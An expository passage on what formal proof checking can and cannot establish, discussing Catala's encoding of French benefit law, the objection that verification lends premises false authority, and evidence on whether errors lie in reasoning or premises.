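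Software can help people find out that a set of premises can't all be true, or that the premises imply something much harder to believe than any of them seemed at first. A kernel can't determine whether a premise is true.

### French benefits

The premises of a legal argument can be more like axioms, because a legislature can make a rule hold by enacting it. *Catala* (2021) introduces a language of the same name for writing laws as programs. Its designers wrote the whole calculation of French family benefits in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law, and used the program to run an online simulator. *DueList* (2026) takes test problems from Catala programs for family benefits, housing benefits and inheritance.

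A Catala program that calculates a benefit separates the reasoning from the premises, much as a formal proof does. If a family and a benefits office agree on the rules and the facts, they can both run the program and get the same amount, so any disagreement about the amount must be about a rule, a fact or whether the program matches the law.

Changing the rules doesn't make earlier calculations wrong. A 2015 reform reduced the payments to wealthy households, but the amounts calculated before it were still correct under the old rules, just as adding an axiom doesn't invalidate old theorems. The facts about a household are more like the premises of a scientific argument, because they can turn out to be false. The calculation starts by using each child's age and income to count the household's dependent children. If an office learns that a child earned more than the family reported, the original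 amount may have been wrong.

### Whether a proof lends its premises false authority

Critics can object that most serious disputes are about premises, so a kernel checks the part of an argument that people are least likely to doubt. Readers who see "formally verified" may trust the whole argument more than they should. This happened to some extent with Gödel's ontological argument. *Two Germans with a MacBook prove that God exists*, a 2013 post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, includes an account of the work that correctly describes axioms as assumptions that can't be proven, then adds that they can be expressed as equations, "And that means they can be proven."

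A worthless argument can also easily pass a kernel's check. The councillor could take "the city should provide free breakfasts" as the only premise and derive the same sentence in one line. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, since every sentence implies itself.

The best reply is that the premises should be shown wherever an argument is said to be verified. In Lean, an author can't hide them from anyone who looks, because they must appear either in the theorem's statement or in the list of axioms it depends on. Benzmüller takes this approach in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, and writes that theologians and philosophers now need to investigate the versions of Gödel's argument that computers have helped to find. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can then name the premise they reject instead of dismissing the whole argument.

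This works well for an argument with five premises about breakfast, but less well for the world models that guaranteed safe AI would require. Those models could contain so many premises that hardly anyone would read them, so most people would have to rely on the claim of verification alone.

There seem to be no good figures on how often published errors are in the reasoning and how often in the premises, which makes the objection harder to judge. The paper Tooby-Smith chose to formalize was one of the first in physics that anyone had tried, and he chose it partly because he thought it was likely to be correct. He worries that many other papers would fail the same test, but we can't estimate how many from a single case. In pure mathematics, Browning and colleagues found seven false theorems among 50. Most were easy to repair, and formalization is very good at exposing such errors.

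In the 2026 studies of social and behavioural research, rerunning the original code on the original data seldom gave completely different results, but about half of the findings failed to replicate with new data. The comparison is rough, partly because the two tests covered different papers and rerunning code doesn't test every inference. Still, it suggests that in fields like these, which depend on data, most of the doubt about findings would remain even if the calculations were checked perfectly.
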